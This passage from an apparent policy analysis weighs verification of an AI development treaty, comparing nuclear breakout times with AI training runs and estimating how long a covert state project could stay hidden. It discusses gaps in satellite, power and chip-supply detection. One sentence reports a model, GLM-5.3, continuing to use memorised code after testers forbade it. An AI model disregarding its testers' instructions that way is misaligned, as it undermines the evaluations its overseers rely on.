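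Later estimates lie between the two. In May the UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. METR had corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The growth is clearly fast, but the 89-day figure is too uncertain to be the basis for a treaty deadline.

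### How quickly open-weight models catch up

When one developer reaches a new capability, others usually reach it too, and some publish their weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one between January and May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. In October 2025, its estimate, which covered almost three years, was three months.

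The lag was longer on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder reports that the institute measured a lag of about four months on narrow tasks and about seven on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

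These figures differ partly because they come from different tests, which can give very different lags even for the same model and the same definition of lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model to match GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag was about seven months.

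The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule. In the four-month estimate, an open-weight model counts as having caught up if its score might plausibly equal the closed model's. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also builds its cyber index differently from its other specialised indexes, so the difference between four months and six or seven does not come entirely from cyber skills.

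The true lag may be longer than any of these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities. That result would put GLM-5.3 ahead of the closed models instead of half a year behind.

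Irregular's findings are a reason to doubt such scores. It reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had found vulnerabilities in open-source code, and memorised code had contributed to about 80% of those runs. Help Net Security reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept using memorised code even after the testers forbade it. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so their scores are in doubt too.

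For a treaty, a four-month lag would have much the same effect as a seven-month one. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran 52 months after its secret sites were revealed, more than seven times the longer lag. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

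### The falling compute requirement

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year, with an interval of 2 to 6. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2, a factor of 2.5 a year, is within that interval.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and scored about seven points higher on Epoch AI's index. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the compute required would have fallen by a factor of about seven in the 21 months between the two releases. The actual reduction was similar, but one pair of models can't confirm the rate, and DeepSeek may have benefited from learning from other companies' models.

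A fixed ceiling on training compute therefore permits more capable models every year. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require about 4 × 10^24 in three years at the central rate, about 1.3 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range, and about 5 × 10^23 at the fast end. The parties would have to keep negotiating lower ceilings to hold capability constant.

### A five-year dispute, from September 2021 to September 2026

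Suppose one government had publicly accused another of violating an AI agreement in September 2021, and the dispute had then followed the timetable of the INF case. The table shows OpenAI's most capable released language model at each step. The scores are from Epoch AI's index, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Step in the INF dispute | Months after the charge | Same point in the example | OpenAI's leading model | Score |
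| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public charge | 0 | September 2021 | GPT-3 | – |
| Second expert meeting | 9 | June 2022 | GPT-3.5 | – |
| Russia deploys the missile | 29 | February 2024 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| First sanctions | 40 | January 2025 | o1 | 143 |
| Ultimatum | 52 | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| US withdrawal | 60 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

The table leaves out many of the models that were released and replaced between the steps. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Between the ultimatum and the withdrawal, it released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, from several companies, also fall within the five years.

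Suppose the accusation had been that a state was secretly training a model as capable as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Meta published the model's weights in July 2024, in month 34. The first sanctions would have come six months later, when anyone could already download a comparable model.

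The compute needed to train such a model would also have fallen. If it fell by a factor of three each year, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would drop to about 9 × 10^22 after five years. Even at the slowest rate in Epoch AI's interval, it would be below 10^24 FLOP, so by the end of the dispute a state could have retrained the model without exceeding the draft treaty's ceiling.

An agreement in force in 2021 might have prevented most of these releases. The example shows how much could happen during a dispute if other developers carried on as they did. A working treaty would be meant to stop them.

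### From open competition to a secret project

All these measurements come from companies that compete openly. They buy chips in bulk, hire publicly and earn money from customers, and they can learn from one another's papers and products. A secret project that violated an agreement would lose some of these advantages. It would probably have fewer chips, and it would have to hide its experiments as well as its main training run, so its training could easily take longer than 90 days.

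A company with 100,000 chips uses many of them to serve customers and try out new ideas. A state in a hurry could put all of its chips into one training run and skip most of the safety testing. Companies have had little reason to find out how fast they could train a model if nothing else mattered, so their records don't show the minimum time needed.

How fast models spread might change even more. Open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier partly because closed companies keep showing them what is possible. If an agreement stopped that race, a compliant country would not catch up with a violator in four months, because catching up would be forbidden. The violator's lead would last until it lost the model or the others left the agreement. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, though a violator could still use any research published before the agreement.

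A secret project could also download an open-weight model already in circulation and go straight to post-training, whereas Z.ai started from its own base model when it made GLM-5.3. The 90 days of pretraining would then have taken place in public, perhaps before the agreement existed, and inspectors looking for a large training run would not find one.

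## Calculation: breakout time for a bomb and for an AI model

A state that starts from a downloaded model has less work left than one that starts from nothing. Enriched uranium gives a state the same kind of head start, which nuclear analysts account for by calculating a breakout time. For a bomb, this is usually the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, using the plants it has declared. Analysts divide the remaining work by the rate at which the machines can do it. The same calculation works for an AI model, but the inputs are much less certain.

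### How much uranium makes a bomb

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The figure allows for manufacturing losses.

Some designs would need less. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* assumes a finished core of 16 kilograms, as in a design that Iraq worked on in the 1980s, and a 20% loss in processing. It also cites experts who think that a moderately skilled team could make a bomb with seven kilograms if it accepted a smaller explosion. So even for uranium, the amount needed is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

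The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goals in the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary are based on these estimates and help determine how often inspectors visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
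| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the violating state has already built every plant it needs, tested its methods on substitute materials and made the rest of the bomb. Such a state could turn stolen metal into bomb parts well within the one-month goal, though it would still have to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

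### Most of the work comes first

In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. To reach 3.5%, a level suitable for power reactors, a plant has to remove about 800 of the other atoms, which leaves seven in 200. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 192 more. A state that makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material.

Analysts measure this work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, known as tails, then

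SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the share of uranium-235 in each stream. To make one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3%, a plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. A significant quantity takes about 5,360 SWU, which the Washington Institute rounds to 5,000.

According to the Washington Institute, each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s) performed between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The table uses the higher figure and 5,060 centrifuges, the number the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran operate. It assumes that Iran has enough starting material and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges.

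| Starting enrichment | Tails | Work for a significant quantity | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (natural) | 0.3% | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| 3.5% | 1% | 1,330 SWU | 3 months |
| 20% | 3.5% | 290 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 62 SWU | 4–5 days |

With the same machines, a stock of 60% uranium cuts the time from about a year to less than a week.

### How the 2015 deal bought a year

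In October 2015, before the deal's limits applied, Iran was operating about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had enough low-enriched uranium gas for roughly seven bombs. The Wisconsin Project calculated that Iran could produce the material for one bomb in 1.6 months.

Cutting the number of centrifuges to 5,060 would have lengthened this only to 2.9 months, because most of the enrichment work was already done. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical analysis written during the negotiations, quotes a description of low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". The deal therefore also capped the stock at 300 kilograms of gas, less than a third of what a bomb would take, and limited enrichment to 3.67%. To make a bomb, Iran would then have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

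By the same arithmetic, the permitted 300 kilograms would still have saved Iran about two months. That puts the breakout time at 10 to 11 months if each IR-1 performed 1 SWU a year, and at a little over 13 months at the 0.79 SWU that the Wisconsin Project derived from production data. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defends the 1 SWU figure, arguing that Iran wanted to build up a large stock quickly and so had little reason to hide its machines' performance.

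The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes the one-year breakout time as a minimum for at least ten years, after which the limits on centrifuges would loosen. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), after seeing Iran's confidential plans for better centrifuges, expected the breakout time to fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

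The calculation also covered only the plants Iran had declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, a route called "sneak-out". A limit on declared centrifuges does not restrict secret plants, so the deal combined the limits with wider inspections.

### From a year to less than a week

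The estimates fell after Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

| Date | Estimated time to make the material for one bomb |
| --- | --- |
| Under the limits | At least 1 year |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| March 2023 | 10–15 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

The 2020 figure comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, and the later ones come from American officials quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Officials estimated a longer breakout time in 2023 than in 2022, although Iran had kept enriching uranium. They evidently made different assumptions, even though inspectors were still measuring the stock.

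The Congressional Research Service reports that a return to the deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year. Iran had developed and built more advanced centrifuges by then, and it would still have known how to make them.

Breakout time measures how quickly a state could produce the material for a bomb, so a short breakout time doesn't show that the state has decided to produce it. Iran was weeks away from having this material for more than three years before the strikes of June 2025, yet there is no public evidence that it produced any.

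Even with the material for a bomb, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association thinks that before the strikes Iran could have built warheads within about six months. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* gives several months to more than a year for a warhead on a delivery system. In 2026, estimates for the material were still shorter than those for a weapon. JNS's *Iran 'frighteningly close' to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says* reports that the secretary told senators in May that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapons-grade uranium. The headline of another JNS article, *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*, gives the longer figure for a weapon.

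Analysts measure breakout time only until a state has enough fissile material for a bomb, because that is the last stage they can expect to see. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment plants are large, but a state can build the weapon itself in small laboratories. The months of hidden work after enrichment give other governments some extra time to respond. A finished AI model may give them much less, since a violator with enough chips can start running it the same day.

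### The same calculation for a training run

Rearranging the earlier formula for training compute gives the time a run takes:

training time = required FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

The calculation for an AI model uses FLOP instead of separative work and chips instead of centrifuges. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table applies this speed to three amounts of training compute: the two thresholds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is somewhat more than xAI used for Grok 3.

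| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 1,500,000 | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 10 days |

The bottom row is optimistic, because a developer would struggle to keep 1.5 million chips equally busy on one run. Lower utilisation can also slow smaller projects considerably. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main training of Chinese models on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 15%, the 145-day run would take 13 months. A violator limited to poorer chips would lose time in the same way.

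Under the same formula, a head start shortens breakout time. A violator that already has a partly trained model needs fewer FLOP, just as a state with 3.5% enriched uranium needs less separative work. Checkpoints and published weights are the AI equivalent of an enriched uranium stockpile, but no treaty can cap their number because anyone can copy the files.

### Why the draft treaty stops at 16 chips

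Scher and colleagues would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. They would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and require parties to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility.

The cluster limit follows from the training-time formula. Scher and colleagues assume that an unmonitored group of 16 H100s uses a faster, less precise number format at 50% utilisation. It could then reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP without permission in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

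The limit does less to prevent further training of existing models. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP ceiling on such training in 73 days. Scher and colleagues included that ceiling because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are public, so a treaty can only try to prevent major improvements to them.

The IAEA bases how often it visits on how quickly a state could convert its material. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so even daily visits would be too infrequent. The draft treaty therefore requires continuous on-site verification at declared data centres, for example with resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored run before it started.

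This works only while the inspectors remain. If a government expelled them, its breakout time would depend on all the chips it owned. With 1.5 million H100s, it could finish the largest run in the table in about ten days. The 2015 deal guarded against this by making Iran shut down most of its centrifuges, whereas the draft treaty lets countries keep their chips and continue to run existing models.

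Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They don't require this because it would also end safe uses of AI. They rely instead on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty. Their draft allows a limit on annual chip production, so that breakout times don't shrink as stocks grow. It also concentrates the chips in known places, where other countries could disable them more easily.

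### What a one-year limit on chips would look like

A treaty could instead limit the machines, as the Iranian deal did. If training the forbidden model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a country with about 40,000 H100s would need a year to do it. To keep breakout time to at least a year, the treaty would have to limit the whole country to that number of chips, which is less than half the number in one of the largest data centres.

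The limit would soon be too high. A kilogram of 90% uranium will always take about 193 SWU under the same conditions. Iran could enrich uranium faster only by getting more or better machines, such as the newer centrifuges that the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates at 3 to 5 SWU a year. AI developers get better chips too, but the computation needed to reach a given capability also falls, by a factor of about three a year on Epoch AI's central estimate. To preserve a one-year breakout time, the limit would have to fall from 40,000 chips to about 13,000 after one year and about 160 after five. At the same rate, the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would fall below one chip within three years.

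Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A jump of that size would immediately cut a one-year breakout time to seven weeks. Their draft treaty would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold at once, for up to 30 days, before the member governments had to approve the change.

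Nobody knows within a factor of 1,000 how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, whereas experts disagree about whether a bomb needs seven kilograms of uranium or 16. On 100,000 H100s, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take three days, and training one with 10^28 would take almost eight years. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set their compute thresholds low.

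The final run is also only a small part of the work. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a violator had to do all of this on the same 100,000 H100s, the project would take 1.8 to 4.1 years, compared with 145 days for the final run alone.

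A violator could probably skip much of the experimentation. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' papers and train on the output of their models. MiniMax fits this explanation, since Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and it spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai fits less well, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to be conclusive.

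The IAEA deals with a similar uncertainty by assuming that the violator has finished its preparations. For an AI treaty, that would mean planning for a breakout time of 145 days rather than four years. This assumption is safer, but it makes the chip limit much stricter. If a country needed to run all the experiments, it could keep 180,000 to 410,000 H100s and still be a year away from the model.

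Countries also have more reason to want chips than Iran had to want centrifuges. Russia had agreed to supply fuel for Iran's only power reactor for ten years, so Iran had no immediate civilian need to enrich uranium. The Wisconsin Project calculated that Iran would have needed about 126,500 IR-1s to make that fuel itself, and that these could also have produced material for 25 bombs a year. No limit on centrifuges could have both allowed a plant of that size and kept Iran a year from a bomb. A limit on AI chips would already face the same conflict, because companies need far more than 40,000 chips to serve their customers.

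AI is easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because the parties could track new chips at a few factories. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to monitor because nobody has a complete list of them, and a hidden stock would shorten the breakout time without anyone noticing.

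### A pause with a margin of two to three years

In September 2026, shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, an essay published online proposed using breakout time to define a pause in AI development. The parties would choose a level of AI from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to develop a dangerous model, rather than freezing AI at its current level or stopping just short of a dangerous one. Under the proposal, a model is dangerous if it could improve itself without human involvement or help someone carry out a biological weapons attack.

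The margin is wide mainly because capable models may speed up work on their successors, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help centrifuges enrich the rest any faster. The last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous model could then take less time than the fifth before it, and a limit set at 80% would give much less warning than it seemed to.

An estimate of breakout time that assumes a constant pace could be much too long. Suppose a project has 36 months of work left at its present pace. If better models speed up the work by 5% every month, the project finishes in 21 months. At about 17% a month, it finishes in 12 months, by which point it is working almost seven times as fast as at the start. The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the real one is at least a year even if the estimate is badly wrong. It describes the one-year minimum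 as somewhat arbitrary, but argues that slow institutions need about that long to react.

The parties could lengthen the breakout time by limiting chips or by deleting models. They could also trade one limit against the other, for example by allowing a stronger model but fewer chips. The proposal would probably require developers to destroy the weights of the strongest models of September 2026, including GPT-6, because by its estimate, the frontier is only one to two years away from models that can improve themselves.

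Deletion can lengthen breakout time only so far, because open-weight models would remain. The proposal puts them six to eight months behind the frontier. By its figures, a violator that started from the best open-weight model would be 18 to 32 months from a dangerous model at the current pace of development. That might not reach even the lower end of the target, so the parties would have to rely on chip limits to make up the difference.

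The threshold would also move. If someone published a more efficient training method or released a model above the permitted level, the parties would lower the limits on models or chips to restore the margin. Under the Iranian deal, analysts could recalculate the breakout time from the centrifuges and uranium that inspectors had counted. The parties to an AI pause would have to agree on how far the best permitted model was from a danger that nobody has measured, and persuade one another that they had deleted the models they gave up.

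## Estimates: how long a secret training project could stay hidden

A breakout calculation starts from the chips that other parties know about, but a covert project uses hidden ones, so the time left to respond depends on how early someone notices them. There are real data on smuggled chips, and researchers have estimated how small a site satellites can find and how many chips China could hide, but they have said much less about how many months a secret project would stay hidden.

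### Why the warning has to come before training

A project that starts from nothing has to acquire chips, build and power a data centre, run experiments and carry out the final training run.

Acquiring the chips in secret is slow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. A secret project that obtained a fifth of those chips would need about a year to collect 100,000.

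Even fast construction can take longer than a 90-day training run. In the best-known example, xAI says it put 100,000 AI chips into a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. A secret builder would probably need longer, since xAI worked in the open. Experiments could take years on the same chips, or much less time if the violator copied published methods.

Suppose a state collects chips for 12 months, builds from month six to month 18, and runs its experiments on chips that have already arrived. It then trains for three months, so the project takes 21 months and the final run takes up a seventh of that. If the accusers need eight months after detection to respond, as in the earlier ten-month example, they would have to detect the project by month 13, five months before the final run begins.

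If the chance of detection is the same every month, the chance of finding the project within n months is

1 − (1 − monthly chance)^n

The table uses invented monthly chances.

| Monthly chance of detection | Found by month 13, in time to respond | Found by month 21 | Found if the search covers only the final run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 23% | 35% | 6% |
| 5% | 49% | 66% | 14% |
| 10% | 75% | 89% | 27% |
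| 20% | 95% | 99% | 49% |

A search that covers only the final training run finds little, and too late. The monthly chance of detection would change over the course of the project. It would probably rise when construction started and fall if the state moved its chips into an existing building.

### What each method can reveal

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the detection methods in eight proposals for AI agreements. It examines how small a site each method can find, but not how long the search would take. The table's evidence on detection delays is therefore mostly indirect.

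| Method | Stage it can reveal | Evidence on the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply records | Acquisition | No estimate for a covert project; smuggling cases took months or years |
| Financial records | Acquisition and construction | No estimate |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction and operation | No estimate; the Krasnoyarsk radar took two to four years |
| Power data | Experiments and final run | No estimate |
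| Human sources | Any | No estimate; past cases vary from months to over a decade |
| Challenge inspections | Any stage at a suspected site | Days after the request, but only once someone suspects the site |
| Monitoring at declared sites | Removal of chips, and forbidden training on lawful ones | Close to none if monitoring is continuous and works |

Supply records could give the earliest warning, because few companies make AI chips and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, the records attribute about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This is a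 rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster today.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centres for only about 15% of the chips, although it looked just for large sites and relied on public sources. An intelligence agency could locate more.

Financial records should also help expose a secret project, since 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. But prosecutors allege that one smuggling scheme diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, so a large sum alone doesn't ensure quick discovery. A state could also pay for the project from a secret military budget.

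A data centre draws a lot of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators could look for that pattern in power records, but they would also find cryptocurrency mines and factories that run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Investigators would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a violating state could forbid.

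Human sources can reveal what sensors don't, such as the purpose of a building or a plan to break the agreement. When they come forward depends largely on luck. A small site also has fewer potential informants because it employs fewer people.

If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, a violator would have to use chips it had already hidden or take them from a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent chips from being taken, because in the worst case they could cut the power to the whole building.

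### Where the 10,000-chip figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat, normally through large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual.

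A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Neither looks distinctive in satellite images.

The figure rests on one open-source analysis, a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish where detection begins to fail, and the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limit, saying that the analysis shows detection is possible at 10,000 chips but that smaller sites may also be detectable, especially by intelligence agencies with better tools. Finding every known data centre above 10 megawatts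 also gives little indication of how many other buildings the software would wrongly flag if it searched a whole country.

Their larger caveat is that if a state deliberately hides a site, they cannot rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. They also do not analyse what response would follow detection or whether it would deter anyone.

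Whether a site with 10,000 chips is too small to matter depends on what the treaty prohibits. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take almost three years to match the compute of Grok 3, but only three days to pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore still be used for a serious violation of that ceiling.

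The threshold is based on heat rather than computing power. As chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt building can hold more computing power, so satellites will miss larger projects unless detection methods improve.

### Chip smuggling as the nearest real data

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have tried to evade the controls ever since. This history is the closest thing to a record of how well anyone can track hidden AI hardware.

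Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two calculations.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China starts from public allegations about chips that left the legal supply chain, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, the indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is about 530,000.

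The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, but each could plausibly sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

The agreement between the two calculations is only somewhat reassuring, because both depend heavily on guesses. The most important is that investigators detected about 25% of the smuggling. Epoch AI based this figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a wide range for it (10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note).

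The dates give a better idea of speed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published its estimate for 2024 in June 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total. The Financial Times was much faster, reporting in July 2025 that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China since April.

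| Disclosure | Date | When the chips moved | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Times investigation | July 2025 | April–July 2025 | Less than 4 months |
| Supermicro indictment | By April 2026 | April–May 2025 | At most 13 months |
| CNAS estimate | June 2025 | 2024 | 5–17 months |
| Epoch AI estimate | April 2026 | 2024–2025 | 4–28 months |
| C4ADS shipment records | September 2026 | 2023–2025 | 8–44 months |

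The Supermicro row covers only the $510 million worth of servers that the indictment explicitly places in China. The table's dates are for public disclosure, but governments often know earlier. Long before the Supermicro indictment, the US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company that received the servers. This was a limited response, made before the public knew about the case.

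Huawei's purchases show that a government can also discover evasion late. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, before the US government found out. IFP also reports that plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations over an AI treaty would probably last longer, and everyone would know what the treaty was going to restrict.

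In at least one case, the United States made its accusation only after the alleged training run had finished. On 23 February 2026, a senior US official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). DeepSeek was expected to release the model as soon as the following week. The official did not say how or when the government had learned of the training, so the case can't show whether the delay came from detecting it or from deciding to disclose it.

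Smuggling is an imperfect model for a covert project. Smugglers' chips had to be sold, and sellers had little reason to hide their sales because selling the chips isn't illegal in China. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, whereas a secret state project would not advertise. On the other hand, smugglers spread their chips among many buyers, and a project that gathered 100,000 of them at one site would be a much larger target for satellites.

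### The AI 2040 estimate

The most explicit forecast of a covert project comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement estimates how much computing power China could keep out of the agreement.

*Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins. It assumes that China is competent at hiding the chips and the United States at carrying out the plan. Inspectors then search for the world's existing chips, finding most in giant data centres and tracing others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The Plan A team estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips this way.

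In the supplement, the team estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the team sees a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. The team's median for the secret project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the median is 0.75% of the total, the middle of the range. In one branch of the story, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%.

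Today's stock of chips is much smaller. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3% of it, the total is about 22 million, and the same percentages would allow a hidden project of 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled amount is more than twice the top of that range, but the two figures are compatible because Plan A would track chips far more strictly than export controls do, and much of the smuggling was not secret.

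"Unambiguous" evidence is a higher standard than the credible evidence that starts the response time, so the United States might suspect a project within this range for a long time before it had proof that strong. It would then face the same problem as in the INF dispute, where the accuser was convinced but others wanted more proof.

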